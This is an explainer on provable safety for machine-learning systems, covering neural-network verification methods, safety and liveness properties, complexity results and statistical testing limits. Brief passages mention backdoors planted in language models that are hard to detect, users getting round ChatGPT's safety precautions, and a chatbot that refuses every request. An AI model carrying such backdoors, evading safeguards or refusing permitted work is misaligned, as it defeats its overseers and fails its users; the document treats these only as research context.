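# Provable safety properties for machine-learning systems: what counts as a guarantee, and how conferences have brought people together to work on it

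## What it means to prove something about a learned system

A provable safety property of a machine-learning system is a statement about the system's behaviour that can be proved mathematically, without testing every case. Engineers already prove such statements about some ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware). Researchers checked seL4 mathematically against a written specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. By contrast, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that deep-learning systems "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior", even as their use spreads in areas such as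 autonomous driving.

Two groups of researchers are trying to supply the missing guarantees: those in formal methods, who prove properties of programs and circuits, and those in AI safety, who want assurance that capable AI systems will not do harm. The two groups use the same terms but sometimes mean different things by them.

### A function with trained numbers in it

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes partly from a model trained on data, usually a neural network. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each label the photograph might deserve. It computes these outputs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, very often replacing anything negative with zero. Training sets the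 weights using an algorithm that makes small adjustments to them, over and over, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

A toy network with a single input x looks like this:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 1)

The 2, the −3 and the −1 are the trained numbers. An input of 0.5 gives an output of 1, and an input of 1.5 gives 1.5. Practical networks are built from the same parts but have thousands or billions of weights.

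Programmers write each line of ordinary software for a reason, and another programmer can usually find the line that performs a given action, such as applying a car's brakes. A neural network has no such line to find. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as programs that emerge from data, without a person directing how the computation should go. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight exactly and can compute the output for any input, yet typically do not know how the network does its task.

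AI models have recently begun to read weights themselves, with limited success. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can write out the weights of a small network directly. Its network for the video game Breakout used only 815 of 20,486 available weights, and two AI models translated it back into a short program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the team tried. Astra did less well at reading networks produced by ordinary training. On three new games, it recovered where things sit on the board but mostly missed how the game works. In all 10 runs, it also identified a small language model that the team had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger for the bad behaviour. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found something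 similar with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When Ahmed shuffled the order of an image classifier's labels, the model still grouped related outputs correctly but named every pair of classes wrongly, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order.

Proof offers a way round this, because a proof can establish that a function's outputs stay within bounds without anyone having to understand how the function produces them.

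### Properties, proofs and tests

A *property* is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. An example for the toy network is "for every x from 0 to 2, the output is at most 2". The output equals 2x for x from 0 to 1, and 3 − x for x from 1 to 2. Neither expression goes above 2 in its range, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs from 0 to 2.

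A *specification* is the written, mathematical form of the properties a system must have. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One of them, as Cordeiro and colleagues recount, is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not output "clear of conflict". In the specification this becomes a range for each of five input measurements and a constraint on the output. The general shape is

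for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where P says which inputs count and Q says what must be true of the output. Even the notation needs care. Cordeiro and colleagues complained in early 2025 that VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for such statements, had no formally defined meaning, which made it hard for users to check that they had written what they intended. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) supplied one.

*Formal verification* means establishing by mathematical proof, usually with software, that a model of a system meets its specification. The algebra above is a small example. The program that searches for the proof is a *verifier*. *Testing* means running the system on chosen or sampled inputs and observing what it does. Someone who tests the toy network at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 sees outputs of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1, and might well conclude that the output never exceeds 1.9. In fact, it exceeds 1.9 for every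 x between 0.95 and 1.1. Any such x is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to refute the property. *Formal verification*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, likewise says that testing examines a finite set of executions, while verification covers all possible behaviours within the assumptions of the formal model. Those assumptions matter a good deal in practice.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. Suppose a crude verifier bounds the two terms of the toy network separately. For x from 0 to 2, the first term lies between 0 and 4 and the amount subtracted lies between 0 and 3, so the output must lie between −3 and 4. This reasoning is sound because the true output always stays within those bounds. The output is in fact at most 2, but the verifier cannot confirm this, so it has to return "unknown", which *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know"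 state. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, settles every property it is given. Splitting the range at x = 1, as the algebra did, would prove that the output is at most 2.

A verifier can use a sound method and still have bugs in its code. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which every property is false and some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. A verifier that reports a proof on this benchmark probably has a bug. Another way to guard against bugs is to produce a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a second, simpler program can check. For the toy network, the certificate would be the split at x = 1 with the formula for each side. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) counted only a handful of verifiers that could produce proofs, and *Proof Minimization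 in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs tend to be extremely large.

### What a guarantee has to say

A property alone is not a guarantee. A guarantee also needs the inputs it covers, the assumptions behind it and the degree of certainty it carries, and it helps to know who or what did the checking. One sentence has room for all of this:

> For system **S**, for all inputs in set **X**, property **P** holds, under assumptions **A**, with certainty **C**, checked by **V**.

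Here is how three familiar kinds of statement fit.

| | "This network keeps its answer under small pixel changes" | "This model passed 10,000 test prompts" | "This AI is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | One image classifier with fixed weights | One version of a language model, with its settings | The model? The product around it? |
| **X** | Every image within distance ε of one given image | The 10,000 prompts | Not stated |
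| **P** | The label stays the same | The answer was acceptable | Not stated |
| **A** | The running program computes the same function as the one in the proof | The graders judged correctly | Not stated |
| **C** | Proof, with no exceptions inside X | Certain for those runs, nothing about others | Not stated |
| **V** | A named verifier, preferably with a certificate | Whoever ran the tests | Not stated |

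The statement about pixels describes *local robustness*, the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. It became a research subject after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to see could flip the classification of even the most accurate networks. The everyday wording leaves out which image is meant and how small the change must be. A proof has to specify both, and it covers only that image and its neighbourhood. Ladner and colleagues describe a typical benchmark as one digit classifier with 100 images, so a verifier that proves every case produces 100 separate guarantees, none of which covers an image outside those neighbourhoods. The entry under A matters too, because *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between the network in the proof and the network as deployed.

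The statement about test prompts is an observation about 10,000 past events. If true, it is useful, because a single bad answer would have refuted the idea that the model never gives one. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation. The paper also cites work on backdoors (behaviours planted in a model that only a secret trigger sets off) that are cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, even by testing more prompts. Drawing conclusions from the 10,000 prompts about those that users will send next month requires an assumption about how the two sets are related, and that assumption needs defending. Similarly, for the Breakout network, agreement in 49,189 game states is strong evidence that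 the translated program is right, but a proof would have to cover every state.

"This AI is safe" is too vague to be shown true or false. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a more precise version, a rule that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. This rule becomes a specification only once somebody has defined "harm" and "cause" mathematically, and they concede that neither is easy to define in general. The resulting claim usually covers much less than "this AI is safe", but somebody can check it.

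### Two meanings of "safety"

In formal methods, a "safety property" is a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous. A *liveness* property is a requirement that some "good thing" eventually happens. These informal definitions go back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1977. In *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) gives "The voltage never exceeds K" as an example of a safety property and "Every request eventually receives a response" as an example of a liveness property.

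Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into an execution that satisfies P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an execution that satisfies P. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program halts with the right answer" combines the safety property "it never halts with a wrong answer" with the liveness property "it halts".

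Safety and liveness properties are tested and proved differently. A finite log can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, since the response might still arrive after the log ends. Adding a deadline, such as "within two seconds", turns the liveness property into a safety property, because a finite log can then show that the deadline was missed. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) explains how the proofs differ. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, whereas to prove liveness, one shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

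By this definition, local robustness and the collision-avoidance rule are both safety properties, since one input with the wrong output is enough to violate either one. First-come-first-served is also on Alpern and Schneider's list of safety properties, though it has little to do with harm. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request is useless, but it will never explain how to build a weapon.

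AI safety researchers use "safety" in a wider sense. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly use it to cover the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form, rather than in the strict sense. The requirement that a car eventually stop for an obstacle is a safety requirement in this wider sense, though a formal-methods researcher would call it a liveness requirement. A reader therefore learns little from the words "provably safe" in a paper's title without checking which property P stands for.

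### "Verified AI" and its difficulties

In an argument first published in 2016, the computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry use "verified AI" for the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematically specified requirements. They say that verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and that each of these is hard to write down for AI. Their running example is a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network looks for obstacles in the camera image and a controller applies the brakes. The requirement is that the car keep a safe distance from everything else on the road.

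"Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" lists five challenges. The first is modelling the environment. Nobody can name everything that might appear on a street, and if the model lets other drivers do anything, a crash is always possible and the verifier reports unrealistic failures. The second is specification, since there is no mathematical definition of a pedestrian. The paper suggests starting from what the whole car must do and working back to what the network must get right. The third is modelling the learned component. The networks in the paper's examples have up to 60 million weights, and some systems keep learning after release. The fourth is developing faster verification algorithms, including ones that return quantities as well as yes or no. The fifth is designing systems to meet their specification from the outset, with monitoring during operation where no advance proof applies.

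Better algorithms help only with finding a proof, and even a flawless proof does not correct errors in the environment model or the specification. Yet much of the progress since 2016 has been on networks in isolation, and the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023), deals with robustness. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that the methods still had trouble with large models and had little real-world validation. Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues named in 2024, returns the focus to the environment by requiring a mathematical model of how a system affects the world.

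Researchers have argued at conferences over what these words should mean. At the 2026 verification contest, part of a symposium in Lisbon, the organisers changed the rule for what counts as a counterexample because, under the old rule, a proof of a property and a refutation of it could both have been marked correct.

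## Proofs that cover every input in a region

Even a narrow range of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier computes with whole ranges rather than testing each input. This method works best on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). A ReLU is *on* when z is positive and outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is *off* and outputs zero. It is linear in each state, and the largest value of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to find.

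### Three bounds for one small network

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)

y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

*Interval arithmetic* computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. Here z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice, but because 4 is above 2.5, it doesn't show whether the property holds. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that h1 and h2 both depend on x2. For y to reach 4, x2 would have to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other.

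The looseness grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured it in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* when they split a verifier's work between two graphics processors and had to fall back on interval bounds inside parts of the network. The limits on the output moved by roughly 2.5 to 5.6 on four-layer networks and by more than 700 on a six-layer network, where they were still correct but too wide to be useful.

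*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the shared inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, one above and one below. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line above is

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2 this becomes h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two units gives

y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because the x2 terms cancel. The lower line matters when a later layer multiplies the unit by a negative weight. It has the form λz, where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. The widely used method CROWN carries such lines back through all the layers to the inputs, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound as much as it can. In this example the bound is still 3, which is not good enough.

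The remaining option is to split the problem by the state of each unit:

| h1 | h2 | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The property holds, but only the third method proves it.

All three methods are sound, but only splitting is complete. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation both have to return "unknown" for the property y ≤ 2.5.

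Complete verification can take a long time because n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Branch-and-bound* reduces the work by splitting a case only when a quickly computed bound fails to prove the property. In the example, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on y, so the verifier splits on h1. If h1 is off, then y = h2, which is at most 2, so this branch is finished. If h1 is on, the relaxation of h2 still allows y to reach 3, so the verifier splits on h2 and finds a maximum of 2 in both cases. It checks three cases instead of four, and in a large network the reduction can be enormous. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual VNN-COMP contest every year from 2021 to 2025, bounds thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor.

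### Local robustness and a stop sign in the rain

Researchers have applied these methods most often to local robustness. For an image x and a distance ε, the property is

for every x′: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

For each other label, the verifier subtracts that label's score from the current label's score and tries to prove that the difference stays positive throughout the region. A classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign has 42 such differences.

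A proof of this safety property for one photograph of a stop sign probably does not cover the same sign in rain. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a traffic-sign benchmark that sets ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. If those are steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the largest region lets each pixel shift by about 6 per cent of the scale. A raindrop on the lens changes some pixels by far more than that, so the rainy photograph is outside the region. Most images in the region have every pixel shifted slightly and independently, like faint static, which no weather would produce.

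Local robustness also does not require the label to be correct. A network that labels the stop sign as a speed limit, and does the same for every neighbouring image, is locally robust at that photograph. So is a network that labels every image "stop". No network that uses two or more labels can be locally robust at every possible image, because it has to switch between labels somewhere, and close to the switch, two nearly identical images get different labels.

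A proof can cover rain only if someone describes rain mathematically. Another benchmark in the contest describes the shearing of handwritten digits with a generative network, which it places in front of the classifier. The region is a range of settings for that generator. A rain generator could be used the same way for stop signs, but the guarantee would cover only the rain it can produce, which might not resemble real rain.

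Even the narrow pixel version of the property is often false. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, with 100 images for each and an ε of about three brightness steps out of 255. On 2,500 cases with ReLU networks and handwritten digits, the verifiers that use graphics processors proved the property 2,180 times and refuted it 128 times. On 2,500 cases with small colour photographs, they proved it 102 times and refuted it 2,262 times. A faster verifier would hardly change the second result. Changing it would require different networks, and some researchers train networks specifically to be robust and easy to verify.

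### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, established the field. The system originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice for inputs between the tested points.

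Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Splitting all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, and earlier verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units without simplifying the problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The verifier represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the pair to break the max(0, z) rule. It then repairs the broken pairs one at a time, and splits a ReLU into on and off cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. The bounds on the variables tighten during the search, so splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the state of all the others.

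With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple warm-up queries, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two.

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties of the aircraft networks (Cordeiro and colleagues count nine). Two of them forbid a network from advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Reluplex also proved a property about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It did so for 41 networks and timed out on four. Those 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing.

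One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and slow. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. Of six properties that each concerned a single network, four held, one timed out and one failed. The counterexample to the failed property was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

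Reluplex also checked local robustness at five points. At one of them, the proof took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1. Katz and colleagues did not claim complete soundness because their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. The VNN-COMP contest still includes the aircraft networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

### Why verification is hard

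Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem of deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is quick to check, given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a method that always solved it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would settle the P versus NP problem. The opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, and a fast method for answering either question would also answer the other.

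The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with at most three terms. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The network adds up the results, and the sum equals the number of clauses only when all of them hold. It must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) does this, because on that range it is zero only at the two ends. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose is also zero at one half, so it does not do the job, but the repair is easy.) Anyone who could verify every such network quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The 2025 contest used the same construction to look for bugs in verifiers, with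 50 solvable puzzles and 50 unsolvable ones.

Restricting the networks does not make verification much easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves coNP-completeness for deep networks only four units wide, with a single input between 0 and 1. Verification can be even harder for networks that store their numbers in a few bits, as many deployed networks do. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, and researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than those in NP.

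NP-completeness alone does not determine how slow the worst case must be. For that, theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that AI had found. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, summarise the results, the new running time is

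2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false.

For verification, the main effect of refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis is to remove the basis for a claim that an existing method was close to the best possible. That method lists every region of the input space on which a network is linear and solves each region separately. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, this takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that no method could do substantially better if the hypothesis was true. A much faster method might exist, although the refutation does not provide one.

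Their other results do not depend on the hypothesis. Verification is still NP-hard. It is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, so it is very unlikely that any method could confine the explosion in running time to a factor that depends on d alone. This second conclusion assumes that FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares the role of this assumption to that of P ≠ NP. The new algorithms do not refute either assumption.

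Brunner and colleagues replace the refuted hypothesis with a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under it, no satisfiability algorithm can have an exponent that is a smaller power of the input length, such as its 0.99th power. The new algorithms do not violate this conjecture. Many old lower bounds still hold under it with a tiny loss in the exponent, and the one for verification appears to be among them. The puzzle networks in the 2025 contest have c + 2v hidden units for c clauses and v variables, so their size grows only in proportion to the puzzle's. By Brunner and colleagues' theorem, if the conjecture is true, no verifier can handle every network with k units in time 2^(k^0.99), even allowing for an extra factor polynomial in the input length.

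None of this speeds up a verifier in practice. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, even with the paper's improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older methods on general 3-SAT only when a puzzle has about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. A faster 3-SAT algorithm also speeds up another problem only if that problem translates into 3-SAT without growing much, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains for several graph problems. The obvious translation of a network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables needs many variables for each unit, so much of the gain could disappear. The new running time is far from polynomial, so P versus NP is still open.

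### How large and how rich

Worst-case hardness does not stop verifiers from succeeding on particular networks, as Reluplex showed. The contest's 2025 benchmarks give an idea of what researchers now attempt:

| Benchmark | Trained numbers | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about turning advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same |
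| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted flows break physical and safety limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label stays the same |
| Image generator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Label stays the same when one pixel, several or all of them change |

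These are problems set for the verifiers, and inclusion on the list doesn't mean that any verifier found a proof. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generator is large but has only five inputs that vary, so a verifier can divide its input region into small pieces. Puzzle networks with only a few thousand weights can be difficult. The vision transformers belong to the same family of designs as today's language models, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make them easier to verify.

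The richest properties require much more than stable labels. For the power grid, the designers had to build the laws of electricity into the network because the specification language had no sines or cosines. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace covers networks that estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft component. One of its properties requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the sensor readings change.

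Complete proofs are now feasible for networks with a few million weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained one for the larger CIFAR-100 network, which has 19 convolutional layers, by dividing its weights between two graphics processors. In a separate memory test, they bounded the output of a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. Memory was the obstacle in the complete proofs, and the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each unit used most of it, far more than the weights did. For larger image models, researchers often use randomized smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee rather than a certain one.

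### Controllers in a feedback loop

The 2017 aircraft proofs cover the advice the network gives, but not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. Answering it requires a model of how the aircraft moves, because each output of the network changes the aircraft's position, which becomes the network's next input.

The usual method, *reachability analysis*, follows a set of states around this loop. It starts with a box of possible starting states and bounds the commands the network could give there. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the states the system could reach under those commands, and feeds the resulting set back into the network. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the property holds for every starting state in the box. The bounds get looser with each pass through the loop, so the sets tend to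 grow. To limit this, verifiers use more flexible shapes than boxes and split the starting set when the bounds get too wide.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 problems of this kind, which four verification tools were run on that year. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units each operates a car's cruise control. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the network must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds, adjusting the acceleration every tenth of a second. The safe distance is a fixed margin of 10 plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. Another problem, VerticalCAS, involves aircraft collision avoidance, with nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The property to check concerns near-collisions themselves, defined as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The model assumes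 that the other aircraft holds a steady, level course.

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed period, such as those five seconds. To cover all future time, engineers look for a function of the system's state that works as a certificate. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is positive. The system can therefore never become unsafe. A *Lyapunov certificate* shows that a system settles at a target, using a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling until the system gets there. If a cart's distance from its target halves every second, the square of the distance can serve as V, because it falls by three quarters each second. These two arguments have the same form as Alpern and Schneider's proofs,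 which use a condition that every step preserves to prove safety and a quantity that cannot fall for ever to prove liveness. Engineers can train a second neural network to serve as B or V, and how they find the function does not matter as long as a verifier can prove that it meets the conditions.

The networks in such proofs are still tiny. A quadrotor benchmark in the 2025 contest, which combines a neural controller with a neural Lyapunov function, has 275 trained parameters in all. Verifiers must prove stability within a limited region around the target, which the benchmark divides into rings according to the value of the Lyapunov function. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to a real quadrotor only if that imitation is accurate enough.

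## Statistical guarantees and the limits of testing

A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on how often a system fails. It holds with stated confidence if the data meet stated conditions. Researchers obtain one by running the system on samples, so the approach works on networks far too large for a verifier. The bound is reliable only if the conditions hold. A result from samples deserves to be called a guarantee if someone has stated how the samples arose and has good reason to think that later inputs will arise the same way.

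### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record counts against any p that makes this chance small. With 5 per cent as the cut-off, the largest p that remains plausible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

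Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model answers 10,000 test prompts acceptably, and the prompts are independent draws from those that users send, its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still fail on 300 of them. The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than 5 per cent of tests of this length would have no failures.

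Aircraft engineers often aim for about one failure in a billion hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies. A single failure during testing raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, a change to the software restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

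Butler and Finelli made this case at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that, at a required rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They then looked at two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

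The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testing also can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

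Butler and Finelli also worked out an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as flying it. If a program receives one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives about 1.3 years of testing. That is feasible if each answer can also be checked quickly.

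### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on injuries.

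Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They have had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result on deaths.

The assumption of a single fixed p can also hide differences between software releases and between places. Waymo pools miles from many releases, and the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* summarises an independent study of about 50 million of these miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The rate of crashes that a driver would typically report to the police was 68 per cent below the human rate overall. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco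 and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall figure is good evidence about those cities taken together, but it is not a guarantee for any one of them and is hardly evidence at all about winter driving in a snowy city such as Minneapolis.

### Randomized smoothing

Testers usually don't know the distribution of future inputs. Randomized smoothing gets round this by adding noise with a distribution that the tester chooses.

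Take any image classifier f. To classify an image x, a program makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on the copies and takes a vote. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the label that f is most likely to give under this noise. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

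R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the share of the area under a bell curve to the left of the point t standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to t. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.16 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift each of 1,000 pixels by about 9 steps out of 255.

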